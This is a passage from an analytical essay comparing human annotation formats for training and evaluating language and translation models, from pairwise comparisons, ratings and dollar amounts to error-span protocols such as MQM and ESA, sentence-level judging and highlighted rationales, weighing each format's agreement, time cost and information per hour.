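Shah and colleagues also tested the formats without any conversion. They estimated the value of every item from the pooled answers of five annotators at a time and, after rescaling, measured the squared error against the true values. For distances, comparisons had about half the error of numbers (0.17 against 0.33). For piano notes (0.44 against 0.51) and misspelled words (0.36 against 0.35), the reported margins of error overlap.

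Even the result for distances is doubtful, so it is weak evidence for comparisons. The pooled estimates had a Kendall's tau of 0.085 with the true order. Kendall's tau runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect one, and 0.085 means about 46 percent of pairs were in the wrong order. That matches the error rate reported in 2014. The later version corrected that rate to 20 percent but still gives the same tau. Perhaps the correction was not applied to the second analysis, or perhaps a few wild guesses distorted the averages.

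### A theorem that leaves most cases open

Shah and colleagues meant their theorem on estimation error as a general rule for choosing between comparisons and ratings. In their model, each of d items has a hidden quality between −B and B. A rating is that quality plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ_R. In a comparison, the annotator perceives the difference between two items' qualities plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ_C, and picks the item that seems better. This model of comparisons is called the Thurstone model, and it is similar to Bradley-Terry but uses the normal distribution.

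Suppose the developer collects n judgments and spreads them evenly over the items or pairs. For ratings, the squared error per item under the best possible analysis, in the worst case, is exactly

σ_R² × d/n

For comparisons, it lies somewhere between

0.0008 κ × σ_C² × d/n  and  (5/κ²) × σ_C² × d/n

where κ = Φ(2B/σ_C) × (1 − Φ(2B/σ_C)), and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. κ is never more than 0.25, and it shrinks as the items differ more widely relative to the noise.

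Both errors are proportional to d/n, so once n is large enough for the theorem to apply, adding items or judgments doesn't change which format is more accurate. A developer can therefore measure the noise in each format on a few items with known answers and apply the result to the whole project.

But the two bounds are very far apart. If σ_C equals B, κ is about 0.022. The theorem then guarantees a win for comparisons only if ratings are more than 100 times as noisy, and a win for ratings only if their noise is less than about 1/240 of the noise in comparisons. Almost any real project falls in between. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that finding the exact boundary would require tighter constants, and leave this to future work.

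In preference data, annotators usually judge two outputs of similar quality for one prompt. Suppose they compare by silently scoring both outputs, an assumption that favors ratings. The comparison then gives only the sign of the difference between the scores, which carries 2/π, or 64 percent, as much Fisher information about the quality gap as the two scores would. It still yields more per hour if two ratings take more than 1.57 times as long as one comparison. In six of the seven Mechanical Turk tasks, giving numbers for the same items took 1.66 to 2.26 times as long as comparing them. For the seventh task, the taglines, the ratio was 1.36.

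This threshold falls if direct comparisons are less noisy than the silent scores, and it rises when one output is much better than the other, because nearly everyone then gives the same answer.

### Ratings of translations

In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) reached a conclusion more favorable to ratings. They had two machine translation systems translate the same 400 German sentences from TED talks into English. Sixteen university students rated the 800 translations one at a time on a five-point scale, and fourteen students compared them in pairs, with the option of stating no preference. The researchers had chosen translations that differed clearly in quality but not in length.

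Annotators agreed about equally in both formats, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for comparisons. Standardizing the ratings, by subtracting each annotator's average and dividing by that person's standard deviation, raised their alpha to 0.28. Standardizing corrects for people who score everything high or use only the middle of the scale. Comparisons can't be corrected this way because they involve no personal scale.

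Annotators who repeated a comparison of two translations were somewhat more consistent with themselves than those who repeated a rating of one (0.51 against 0.40), but with so few people the difference could be chance. Annotators also found comparisons slightly easier, with an average of 5.7 against 4.8 for ratings on a scale where 10 meant very easy. Those giving ratings struggled to weigh one type of error against another and to score long sentences with a few serious mistakes, while those making comparisons struggled when both translations were similar or equally bad.

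Agreement rose further when the researchers kept only the most self-consistent annotators. It reached 0.51 with eight of the sixteen who gave ratings, and 0.39 with five of the fourteen who made comparisons. This filter discards at least half of the hours a developer has paid for, so the higher agreement doesn't by itself mean more information per hour.

Kreutzer and colleagues next trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, and checked each model's scores against the number of edits needed to turn a translation into a professional one. The rank correlation had a magnitude of 0.22 for ratings and 0.13 for comparisons. They also used the reward models to train a translation system. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with professional translations on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with ratings and to 27.8 with comparisons.

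These results are for a fixed set of translations, not a fixed number of hours. One pass through the material took 1,000 ratings or 500 comparisons, including repeats. If the ratios from Mechanical Turk carried over, the ratings would have taken between 1.4 and 2.3 times as long, so their 40 percent larger gain in BLEU could be a better or a worse yield per hour.

The test of the reward models also favors ratings, because it ranks translations of different sentences against each other, whereas the annotators who made comparisons only compared translations of the same sentence. A reward model trained on their choices has no direct evidence on whether a good translation of one sentence beats a mediocre translation of another. When the researchers simulated the feedback with an automatic quality score, which has no human inconsistency, the correlations were 0.26 for ratings and 0.13 for comparisons.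 Much of the gap therefore seems to come from what the formats record and how the models learn from them, rather than from the annotators' reliability.

Converting agreement into bits gives a similar result. An alpha of 0.24 corresponds to roughly 0.18 bits per comparison, and 0.28 to roughly 0.24 bits per standardized rating, so rating both translations yields about 0.47 bits. That is 2.6 times as much information as comparing them, and rating both probably takes less than 2.6 times as long. But some of that information is about how well the systems translated one sentence relative to another, which doesn't help a developer who only needs to know which of two answers to the same prompt is better.

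So the two studies disagree less than they seem to. Shah and colleagues mostly scored people on whether they ordered two items correctly, while Kreutzer and colleagues tested how well a model could predict quality across all the translations. Conditions in the second study also favored ratings. Its students chose from five labeled points, whereas Mechanical Turk annotators had to come up with a figure in miles or hertz. The Mechanical Turk annotators also gave at most 25 numbers in one task, which is too few to learn much about a person's habits, while the translation study had hundreds of ratings to standardize.

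Standardizing assumes that a person's scale is only shifted or stretched. Wang and Shah warn in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* that such corrections often do poorly because people's scoring habits are far more complex. For instance, one annotator may be harsh only on bad answers, and another may treat 4 and 5 as the same.

### Rankings and strength of preference

As an alternative to a single comparison or two separate ratings, developers can show annotators more outputs at once, which yields more judgments from the same reading. An annotator who has read four answers could make two separate comparisons, together worth at most 2 bits, pick the best of the four, also worth at most 2 bits, or rank all four, worth at most 4.6 bits. However, ranking takes longer, and people make more mistakes as the number of options grows.

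An earlier draft of *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) extends the paper's theorem to the task of picking the best of m items. The error depends on the total number of items and the number of judgments in the same way for every m, so larger sets can reduce it only by a constant factor. The theorem does not give the best set size, but the draft cites advice from psychology against showing people more than seven options.

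Rastogi and colleagues needed statistically independent comparisons, so they split each ranking into pairs that share no items. These pairs are independent under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairs, but this method gives only four independent ones.

Another option is to ask annotators how much better the preferred output is. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) collected both ratings and comparisons of this kind on the same material. Annotators first rated two answers from a language model on several five-point scales, then compared them on a six-point scale that ran from the first being much better to the second being much better, with no option for a tie. Three to five people judged each pair.

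The two formats largely agreed. The difference between two answers' helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the strength of the preference, though the correlation would probably be lower if different people had supplied the ratings and the preferences. When both answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 percent of cases. Comparisons pick up these differences, which a five-point scale is too coarse to record.

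Comparisons also lost information, because the researchers dropped 10 percent of pairs on which annotators differed too widely and another 22 percent on which the preferences averaged about zero. These pairs took annotator time but gave the reward model no preference to learn from. Ratings of the same answers can still show whether both were good or both were bad.

Wang and colleagues trained reward models on each kind of record and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers in which one is known to be better.

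| Training data | Score on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Plain comparisons | 91.5 |
| Comparisons with strength, as a required gap | 91.5 |
| Comparisons with strength, as a weight | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons with strength as a weight | 93.7 |

Sampling error on a test of this size is about half a point per score, so ratings are effectively tied with comparisons weighted by strength. Plain comparisons appear to be worse.

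How the training method uses the strength of a preference matters as much as whether annotators record it. In the second row, the method required a larger gap in score for a stronger preference, which did not help. In the third row, it multiplied the penalty for a wrong prediction by one, two or three according to the strength, as if the strongest preferences had been recorded three times. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data matters little as long as the training method uses all the information in it. Their early attempts support one exception, because Bradley-Terry models trained on comparisons derived from ratings were worse than those trained on comparisons that annotators made directly. This fits the results from Mechanical Turk.

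The best model in the study used both comparisons and ratings. Collecting both could also yield more per hour, because an annotator who has read two long answers to rate them needs little extra time to say which is better. But the study didn't compare equal amounts of human time. The best model used two sets of judgments, so part of its lead may come from having more data.

### Asking for an amount of money

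"Slightly better" and "much better" have no fixed size, and one person's "much" may be another's "slightly". To get around this, Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, used a method from economics. They asked five annotators how much they would hypothetically pay to replace one answer with another, and collected more than 25,000 such amounts. Unlike ratings, dollar amounts can be compared as ratios, so an improvement worth $5 is worth five times as much as one worth $1. To make annotators comparable, the researchers divided each person's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts.

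Whitfill and Slocum argue that a developer can't learn from comparisons alone which model is best, however many they collect. Suppose model A corrects a dangerous error in a medical answer, an improvement worth 100, while model B has slightly better wording on two other prompts, each worth 0.2. B wins two of the three comparisons, but A is far more valuable. They prove that no training method based only on comparisons can always pick the best available model, because the same choices are compatible with different opinions on which prompts matter most. Training does involve such tradeoffs. In one DPO run, error fell on average but rose on 27 percent of the prompts they tracked.

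The Bradley-Terry model infers the size of a gap between two answers from how often one wins, but Whitfill and Slocum raise two objections to relying on this. The weaker one is that most datasets contain only one comparison of each pair, so there is no frequency to observe, although a reward model can pool evidence from similar pairs. The stronger objection is that how often people agree shows how easy a difference is to see, which is only loosely related to how much it matters. Nearly everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone will prefer one without dangerous medical advice, even though the medical advice matters more.

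The amounts did contain usable information. A model trained on them predicted the amounts for new pairs with 56 percent less squared error than a model trained on plain choices. This comparison favors the first model, because the second was not trained on amounts and nothing in its training put its scores on the same scale. According to the abstract, training on amounts also gave better results on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, which is a more independent test.

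The annotators said that naming an amount made each item take roughly 6 to 10 percent longer than a plain choice. If that impression, which was not measured, is right, the break-even rule requires the amount to add only about 6 to 10 percent more information. It might not add that much for a developer who only wants to know which answer is better. Based on the repeat rates in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, knowing which preferences are strong adds less than 10 percent to what comparisons reveal about the better output. But the amount is well worth a few extra seconds per item to a developer who has to weigh a medical error against a clumsy sentence, because it supplies information that no number of plain comparisons could.

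## How long do span annotations take, and do they measure quality better?

Pairwise comparisons and ratings each produce one overall verdict. Span annotation also records where the faults are and how serious each one is. Machine translation is the best field for checking whether this detail is worth the time, because researchers there have tried different protocols on the same texts. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) holds a yearly contest in which people judge competing systems, and its organizers have changed the protocol several times since 2006. Annotators usually see a whole document but judge one segment at a time, typically a sentence or a paragraph.

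### Three protocols

In Direct Assessment, which WMT adopted in 2017, the annotator reads the source segment and its translation and rates the translation with a single score from 0 to 100.

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) has no overall score for the annotator to give. The annotator marks each faulty passage, picks a type of error from a long list (mistranslation, grammar, terminology and so on) and labels the error major or minor. A major error seriously changes the meaning or makes the text hard to use. A formula then turns the marks into a score:

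score = −5 × (number of major errors) − 1 × (number of minor errors)

Error Span Annotation (ESA) combines the two. The annotator marks each faulty passage as a major or minor error, without classifying its type, and then gives an overall score from 0 to 100 with the marks still visible. An omission leaves no text to mark, so the annotator clicks a "missing" label at the end of the segment.

An example in *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) shows why the protocol's overall score can differ from a count of errors. A system translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" into German with a verb that means typing something in. The wrong verb also required the wrong auxiliary, so the annotator marked two words for one mistake and gave the sentence a score of 70. The MQM formula would have counted the mistake twice. It also penalizes length, since a paragraph twice as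 long but of the same quality loses twice as many points.

MQM became the standard for expert evaluation after *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) used it on top systems from the 2020 contest. The study's professional translators ranked the systems very differently from the contest's crowd workers and clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. But the annotators and the protocol both differed, so this comparison alone can't show which caused the different results.

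### ESA against MQM

Kocmi and colleagues ran a closer comparison on 13 sets of English-to-German translations from the 2023 contest, twelve by machines and one by people. They analyzed the 2,027 translated segments that every protocol covered. Ten professionals with MQM experience annotated the translations with MQM. Eight bilingual annotators used ESA, and ten translators then repeated the ESA annotation. The researchers took the Direct Assessment scores from the contest and used the contest's MQM annotations, which a separate group of experts had made, as their reference.

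The median segment took 38 seconds with MQM and 29 seconds with ESA. Annotators differed a lot in speed, so the researchers also averaged each person's median, which gave 49 seconds for MQM and 34 for ESA. ESA took about a quarter less time by the first measure and just under a third less by the second. The researchers had no times for Direct Assessment, and say only that it is "anecdotally and intuitively much faster" than MQM. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether giving one plain score yields more or less information per hour than marking errors.

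ESA and the repeated MQM each ordered 74 of the 78 pairs of translation sets (94.9 percent) the same way as the reference, with 13 sets compared in all. ESA took less time, and its annotators earned half the hourly wage of the MQM professionals. The choice of reference should, if anything, have helped MQM. Direct Assessment matched the reference on fewer pairs, but some of that difference may reflect a different notion of quality, because its scores depend more on fluency and style.

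When the researchers ignored ESA's final scores and applied the MQM formula to its marks, the resulting ranking was worse than under either full protocol. So for ranking systems, the ESA annotators' ratings were their most useful output, and the marks helped mainly because annotators made them before rating.

It is harder to judge which protocol gives more consistent scores. Two months later, the same annotators redid some of the documents. The Pearson correlation between their old and new scores was 0.40 for ESA and 0.19 for MQM, but Kendall's tau, which uses only the order of the scores, was 0.15 for ESA and 0.21 for MQM. (The paper's text reports ESA ahead on every measure, but its own table contradicts this.) The yield per hour depends heavily on the statistic. Applying the formula for repeated ratings to the Pearson correlations gives an I/T of about 39 bits per hour for ESA and about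 11 for MQM. Converting the Kendall values to correlations first, on the rough assumption that scores are normally distributed, gives about 20 for both. MQM scores are far from normal, with most segments at or near zero and a few far below it, so a handful of bad segments can dominate a Pearson correlation.

Oddly, ESA annotators agreed less with their own earlier scores (Kendall's tau 0.15) than the two separate ESA groups agreed with each other (0.25). The repeat annotation was probably too small or too noisy to show which protocol is more consistent.

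### Why marking errors first may improve the score

Kocmi and colleagues argue that marking errors primes annotators for scoring. An annotator who has just marked three mistakes can see them on the screen when choosing a score, and is less likely to rely on a general impression of fluency. Marking also makes annotators read more slowly.

The final score can also reflect problems that the annotator didn't mark. To check attention, the researchers replaced part of some translations with random words, producing sentences like "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense." ESA annotators marked the planted error only 56 percent of the time, but they gave the damaged version a lower score than the original 86 percent of the time. Many of them evidently noticed a serious problem and lowered the score without marking it. MQM annotators, who can affect the score only through their marks, marked 76 percent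 of the planted errors, and their scores were lower for the damaged version 78 percent of the time.

Annotators' overall scores largely followed the errors they marked. The weights that best reproduced the ESA scores from the marks were 4.8 for a major error and 1 for a minor one, close to MQM's five to one. So MQM's formula has the relative weights about right, but it leaves out the annotator's judgment of the errors' combined effect.

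I still consider priming a plausible but not established explanation, because the experiment had no group that gave scores under the same conditions without marking errors first. The contest had collected the Direct Assessment scores separately.

### Different people, different numbers of errors

The contest's MQM experts marked 3.37 errors per segment, while the professionals who repeated the work for Kocmi and colleagues marked 0.53 on the same translations, though both groups had experience with MQM. A developer who reads that a protocol takes 38 seconds therefore also needs to know how many errors the annotators found in that time.

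*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026) reports gaps just as wide on English-to-Russian translations from the 2024 contest. The contest's annotators spent a median of 34 seconds on each segment with ESA. In-house annotators, using nearly the same ESA setup, spent about two and a half minutes. Thirteen professional translators spent more than six minutes using a richer protocol called RATE, which has eleven error types, five severity levels, a comment on each error, and separate scores for accuracy and fluency.

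*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) provides more tightly controlled timings, from professional translators judging English-to-Japanese translations. A small experiment compared ESA with a revised version that has clearer instructions and a scale in steps of five points. A larger experiment, with different annotators, used the revised version throughout and varied how many translations of the same document appeared side by side.

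The last column below shows the number of errors marked divided by the time taken. The figure for Popov and colleagues is rough because they report median times but average numbers of errors.

| Study | Protocol | Time per segment | Errors per segment | Errors per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popov and colleagues | ESA, contest annotators | 34 s | 0.65 | 68 |
| Popov and colleagues | ESA, in-house annotators | 148 s | 3.34 | 81 |
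| Popov and colleagues | RATE, professional translators | 379 s | 4.66 | 44 |
| Zouhar and colleagues, small | ESA | 151 s | 2.8 | 67 |
| Zouhar and colleagues, small | Revised ESA | 167 s | 3.5 | 75 |
| Zouhar and colleagues, large | Revised ESA, one translation shown | 78 s | 1.9 | 89 |
| Zouhar and colleagues, large | Revised ESA, three translations shown | 54 s | 1.5 | 102 |

Time per segment varies elevenfold in this table, but errors found per hour vary by little more than a factor of two, because annotators who take longer mostly find more errors. The RATE translators found the fewest per hour, but they also recorded a type, a finer-grained severity and a comment for each error, and errors still unmarked after two minutes are presumably harder to find.

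Slower work also separated the systems better. Overall scores for eight sets of translations distinguished only two groups of systems with the contest's ESA annotations, six with the in-house annotations and seven with RATE. The in-house annotations took about four times as long per segment as the contest's and added four groups. RATE took two and a half times as long as the in-house annotations, at double the hourly wage, and added one. RATE's lead over the in-house annotations was larger when scores were computed from the marked errors, which distinguished four groups for the contest's annotations, five for the in-house ones and eight for RATE. Since each protocol had its own annotators, Popov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the protocol from that of the people, and they suspect that the people matter more.

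Showing three translations at once cut the time per segment by 31 percent, because annotators read the source only once for all three. The average gap between different annotators' scores for the same translation also fell, from 20 points to 17. Zouhar and colleagues recommend the format for these reasons. But annotators also marked about a fifth fewer errors per segment, so the time per marked error fell by only 13 percent. The format is therefore more useful for collecting scores than for collecting marked errors.

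Annotation can take longer than six minutes. In *Beyond Prompts* (2026), another study of Russian translations, expert translators working in a side-by-side mode took a median of 14 minutes per segment, compared with 5 minutes for less specialized annotators.

### Marking errors against simply choosing

None of these experiments includes a simple protocol with known costs. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. The same professional translators judged the same Chinese-to-English and English-to-German translations in three ways: MQM on single translations, MQM on two translations side by side, and plain pairwise comparison on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. The researchers estimate that plain comparisons cost about a third less than MQM.

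MQM takes about 50 percent longer, so if cost is proportional to time, it has to provide about 50 percent more information to break even. It didn't provide that much more about which translation is better. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between annotators, was 0.22 and 0.23 for MQM in the two languages and 0.24 in both for plain comparisons. Side-by-side MQM had the highest agreement, at 0.25 and 0.36, but the study doesn't report how long it took.

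The system rankings support the same conclusion. The researchers deliberately picked ten pairs of systems that were close in quality. Plain comparisons found a statistically significant difference in eight of them, and each version of MQM did so in six. All three protocols favored the same system in nine of the ten pairs, and in the tenth the difference that plain comparisons found was not significant. Song and colleagues reasonably warn that plain comparisons produce more ties and may miss subtle differences, but in these ten pairs the cheaper protocol separated more systems. A developer who only needs to know which of two models translates better should probably not pay annotators to mark errors.

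### Agreement on scores and agreement on spans

Two annotators can give a translation the same score but mark entirely different words. If each marks one minor error that the other misses, both annotations score −1 under the MQM formula. Agreement on spans therefore has to be measured separately from agreement on scores, and span agreement is poor.

*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) measured both. For spans it used F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls whenever one annotator marks something that the other doesn't. Even when a single overlapping character counted as a match, F1 between human annotators was 0.51 for MQM and 0.45 for ESA. It was 0.33 and 0.23 for minor errors, and 0.20 for ESA's "missing" label. With MQM, annotators hardly agreed on which segments had no errors (0.10).

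Agreement on scores was also mostly low, with alpha below the 0.667 that researchers often require for even tentative conclusions. The main exception was translation into Egyptian Arabic, where alpha was above 0.90. That high agreement means very little, because about 60 percent of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic instead, and annotators gave those a zero.

Much of the disagreement on spans comes from errors that people overlook. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) had professional translators review their own earlier MQM annotations. The translators deleted only about 10 percent of their marks, but added 30 percent more in one language pair and 41 percent more in the other. Song and colleagues found the same problem when two translations shared an error. Annotators who saw the translations separately marked the error consistently only 27 percent of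 the time in Chinese-to-English and 45 percent in English-to-German. When they saw the two side by side, this rose to 68 and 79 percent.

Low overlap between annotators also makes it hard to say which protocol finds the right errors. In the study by Popov and colleagues, the RATE translators marked 65 percent of the errors that the in-house ESA annotators had marked, and the ESA annotators marked 52 percent of those the translators had marked. The researchers take this as a sign that the translators caught subtler problems. But two in-house annotators using the same ESA protocol overlapped by only 59 percent, so annotators using different protocols disagreed about as much as two people using the same one.

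If a developer only wants to rank systems, missed errors matter little, as long as annotators miss about the same share of errors in every system. The professionals in Kocmi and colleagues' experiment marked less than a sixth as many errors as the reference group but put 95 percent of the system pairs in the same order.

Missed errors matter a lot when the developer uses the marks to locate errors, for instance to train a model, because every unmarked passage then counts as correct. Suppose again that one sentence in ten contains an error and that annotators wrongly mark 5 percent of the good sentences. If they catch 56 percent of the errors, as the ESA annotators did with the planted ones, each sentence yields 0.12 bits about where the errors are. If they catch 76 percent, as the MQM annotators did, each yields 0.20 bits. That is about 70 percent more information for 31 to 44 percent more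 time, so MQM would give more per hour for locating errors, even though ESA gives more for ranking systems. MQM would not give more per dollar if its annotators cost twice as much. Both yields are probably too high, because real errors are harder to spot than the random words planted as errors.

Annotators leave some faults unrecorded because the protocol gives them no good way to mark them. Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, built documents by mixing segments from different translation systems, so that names, tone and forms of address could change from one segment to the next. Ten professional translators made 18,420 ESA judgments of these and ordinary English-to-Korean translations. The ordinary documents averaged 86.1 points and the mixed ones 86.9, and the numbers of marked errors were equivalent too. Yet when people saw matching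 passages of both kinds and had to pick the one by a single translator, they were right 87 percent of the time.

### Judging answers sentence by sentence

Unlike translations, answers from a language model often can't be checked against a source text segment by segment, and the useful level of detail for rating them seems to depend on what annotators are asked to judge. *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 300 answers to real patients' questions, a third of them written by physicians and the rest by GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Six physicians judged whether the answers were correct, were relevant and communicated risks. In the coarse protocol they rated each answer as a whole, and in the fine one they rated up to six randomly chosen sentences from it. Three physicians judged each answer, and all six used both protocols.

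The table gives agreement as Randolph's kappa. For the coarse protocol and for individual sentences, all ratings were reduced to three levels. The last column shows agreement after combining the sentence ratings into one yes-or-no verdict per answer. For correctness, an answer failed if any sentence was false.

| Question | Whole answer | Sentences | Verdict from sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
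| Is it relevant? | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Does it communicate risks? | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

Bologna and colleagues conclude that developers should check correctness sentence by sentence and relevance for the answer as a whole. This makes sense because a physician can check one claim against medical knowledge, but a sentence's relevance depends on the rest of the answer. Risks are hard to judge under either protocol because the annotator has to think of what the answer should have included.

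The gain for correctness is less certain, however, because Randolph's kappa assumes that chance agreement depends only on the number of options, not on how often annotators use each one. In the fine protocol, the average correctness ratings were 0.98, 0.93 and 0.99 out of 1 for the three sources of answers. Annotators who each approved a random 97 percent of items would reach a kappa of nearly 0.9 on a yes-or-no question. The high agreement may therefore arise mainly because almost every sentence was correct, so it is weak evidence that physicians would find the same false ones.

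The fine protocol also raised the correctness score of the physicians' answers, from 0.78 when annotators rated whole answers to 0.99 when they rated individual sentences. The researchers suspect that annotators marked the whole answers down for being short. Some answers may also have left out something important, which annotators can't detect by checking one sentence at a time.

Judging an answer took 239 seconds on average with the coarse protocol and 460 with the fine one. These times cover all three questions, so they don't show how long a sentence-level check of correctness alone would take. On a seven-point scale, the six physicians reported somewhat more mental demand (4.5 against 4.0) and effort (4.8 against 4.0) with the fine protocol, but less frustration (1.5 against 2.5), though differences among so few people are only suggestive.

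### Judging only part of a text

Sentence-level annotation takes longer as texts get longer, but annotators can save time by judging only some of the sentences. Bologna and colleagues found that ratings based on three sentences per answer correlated above 0.8 with ratings based on six, and they estimate that judging three would take about as long as the coarse protocol. But they based this estimate on the six-sentence data. Physicians still have to read the question and the answer before judging the first sentence, so halving the number of sentences probably saves less than half the time.

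*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence, from summaries of about 200 words. Annotators judged whether summaries of short stories and biomedical papers were faithful to the source, either with one rating for the whole summary or with a yes or no for each clause. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between annotators' scores for the same story summary was 18.5 when they rated whole summaries and 6.8 when they judged clauses. For the biomedical papers, it fell from 11.8 to 7.3. Averaging many yes-or-no answers explains some of that drop, but clause judgments also gave much more precise estimates, from the same number of summaries, of how well automatic measures track human judgment. Both protocols ranked the systems in the same order.

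Scores based on a random half of the clauses ranked the summaries much as the full set did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89, but the standard deviation between annotators rose by 30 to 40 percent.

Judging half of a summary's clauses saves less than half the time. In a related experiment on story summaries, the median clause took 41 seconds, but the first five took 116 seconds each because annotators were still getting to know a source of some 5,000 words. If a summary has 24 clauses and the later ones take 41 seconds each, judging all of them takes about 23 minutes and judging half takes about 14, or nearly two thirds as long. A developer could therefore cover about one and a half times as many summaries in the same number of hours. The extra summaries roughly make up for the added noise, and the wider coverage is a gain if summaries by the same system vary a lot in quality.

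Judging only part of a text works less well when errors are rare. If one of 24 clauses is false, an annotator who judges a random half of them has a 50% chance of never seeing it. Krishna and colleagues note this limit but found that the systems they tested in 2023 made many errors. For a model that makes few, partial judging can still give a fair average score over many texts, but it can't show that any particular text is free of errors.

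## Do richer labels train better models for the same human time?

Span annotation can be a slow way to rank systems but still a good way to train them. A verdict on a whole text doesn't show which part earned it, so a model trained on such verdicts faces a credit assignment problem. If annotators reject a 300-word answer because of one false date, training also penalizes the rest of the answer. These accidental penalties average out over many verdicts. Highlighting the date reduces the number of verdicts needed, but it takes time that annotators could have used to give more of them. A fair test therefore compares models trained on each kind of label, with the same number of annotation hours for each. Few experiments do this exactly, but several come close enough to estimate the result.

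### Highlighted reasons in movie reviews

Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, used 2,000 movie reviews, half positive and half negative. In 1,800 of them, one of the researchers highlighted phrases that supported the review's verdict, such as "the romance was enchanting", averaging almost nine per review. They then trained a simple classifier that gives every word a positive or negative weight and adds up the weights. For each highlighted phrase, they made a copy of the review without it and required the classifier to be less confident about the copy than about the original. This moves weight onto the words in the phrase and away from words that just appeared in the same review.

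With 1,600 training reviews, the highlights raised accuracy from 88.5 to 92.2 percent, removing about a third of the errors. The team timed two of the researchers and two paid students. Three of them took 1.6, 1.9 and 2.4 times as long when they highlighted reasons as when they gave only a verdict, and the fourth, a student, took 4.5 times as long.

The table assumes one minute for a plain verdict, which was the other student's pace, and two minutes for a verdict with reasons.

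| Reviews | Reviews with reasons | Hours | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0 | 13 | 86.9% |
| 800 | 400 | 20 | 89.2% |
| 800 | 800 | 27 | 89.3% |
| 1,600 | 0 | 27 | 88.5% |
| 1,600 | 800 | 40 | 91.7% |
| 1,600 | 1,600 | 53 | 92.2% |

Annotators spent 20 hours labeling 800 reviews, giving reasons for half of them, and the resulting classifier was about as good as one trained on 27 hours of plain verdicts. The two classifiers' scores differed by 0.7 points, or one or two reviews in a test set of 200. The mixed protocol takes less time than the plain one if labeling a review with reasons takes less than three times as long as labeling one without. Three of the four annotators were under that limit, and the fourth was well over it.

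The advantage probably grows with the budget. Doubling the plain reviews from 800 to 1,600 added 1.6 points. If another doubling added as much, 53 hours of plain verdicts would reach about 90 percent, while the same hours spent on fewer reviews with reasons reached 92.2 percent. Reasons also have diminishing returns, as highlighting them in the second half of the reviews added almost nothing.

A better training method can get more out of the same human work. In *Modeling Annotators*, Zaidan and Eisner (2008) reused the highlights and modeled how people choose them. Annotators tend to highlight words that strongly support the verdict, but they also include neighboring words to complete a phrase. A model that learns this habit for each annotator doesn't have to treat every highlighted word as important, and they found that it used the highlights more effectively than the deleted-phrase method.

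However, some of the benefit of richer labels may not require a person. *Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification* (2010) reports that software-generated highlights helped as much as human ones. A rich protocol should therefore be compared both with plain verdicts and with plain verdicts plus whatever detail the developer could get without annotators.

### Marking errors against correcting them

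*Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020) compared two rich protocols. Ten students, all native German speakers, worked on machine translations of English TED talks. Each marked the wrong words in 100 sentences, corrected another 100 and chose between the two methods for a further 100.

Kreutzer and colleagues found that correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it, and 42 seconds longer on average, which implies about 10 seconds for a marking and 53 for a correction. Correcting also took about twenty times as many clicks and keystrokes. The researchers conclude that markings took "several orders of magnitude" less effort, which is more than either measured difference.

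Annotators agreed more on corrections than on markings, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.54 against 0.20 for the share of words each annotator changed or marked. If alpha is treated as a correlation between repeated ratings, a correction gives roughly 0.56 bits per sentence about how bad the translation is, and a marking roughly 0.16. That is three and a half times as much information, but a correction takes five times as long, so markings yield more per hour, about 55 bits against 38. The estimate leaves out the corrected wording, which a marking doesn't supply.

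Some corrections are also unnecessary. Annotators left 26 percent of the sentences untouched when marking but only 0.3 percent when correcting, and Kreutzer and colleagues found that they rewrote translations that were already accurate and fluent. Markings, in contrast, omit some errors, because an annotator can't mark a missing word or a wrong word order.

The researchers then trained the translation system further on each kind of feedback. Training on corrections taught the system to produce the corrected sentence. Training on markings made the unmarked words in its own translation more likely and the marked words less likely. The hours in the table come from the average times above. METEOR, like BLEU, compares the output with a human translation, but it also credits synonyms and related word forms.

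| Training data | Human hours | BLEU | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 23.9 | 42.7 |
| Random markings | 0 | 24.1 | 43.5 |
| Human markings | 3 | 24.6 | 44.2 |
| One score per sentence, from the markings | 3 | 24.5 | 43.8 |
| One fifth of the corrections | 3 | 24.1 | 44.2 |
| All corrections | 15 | 24.6 | 44.7 |

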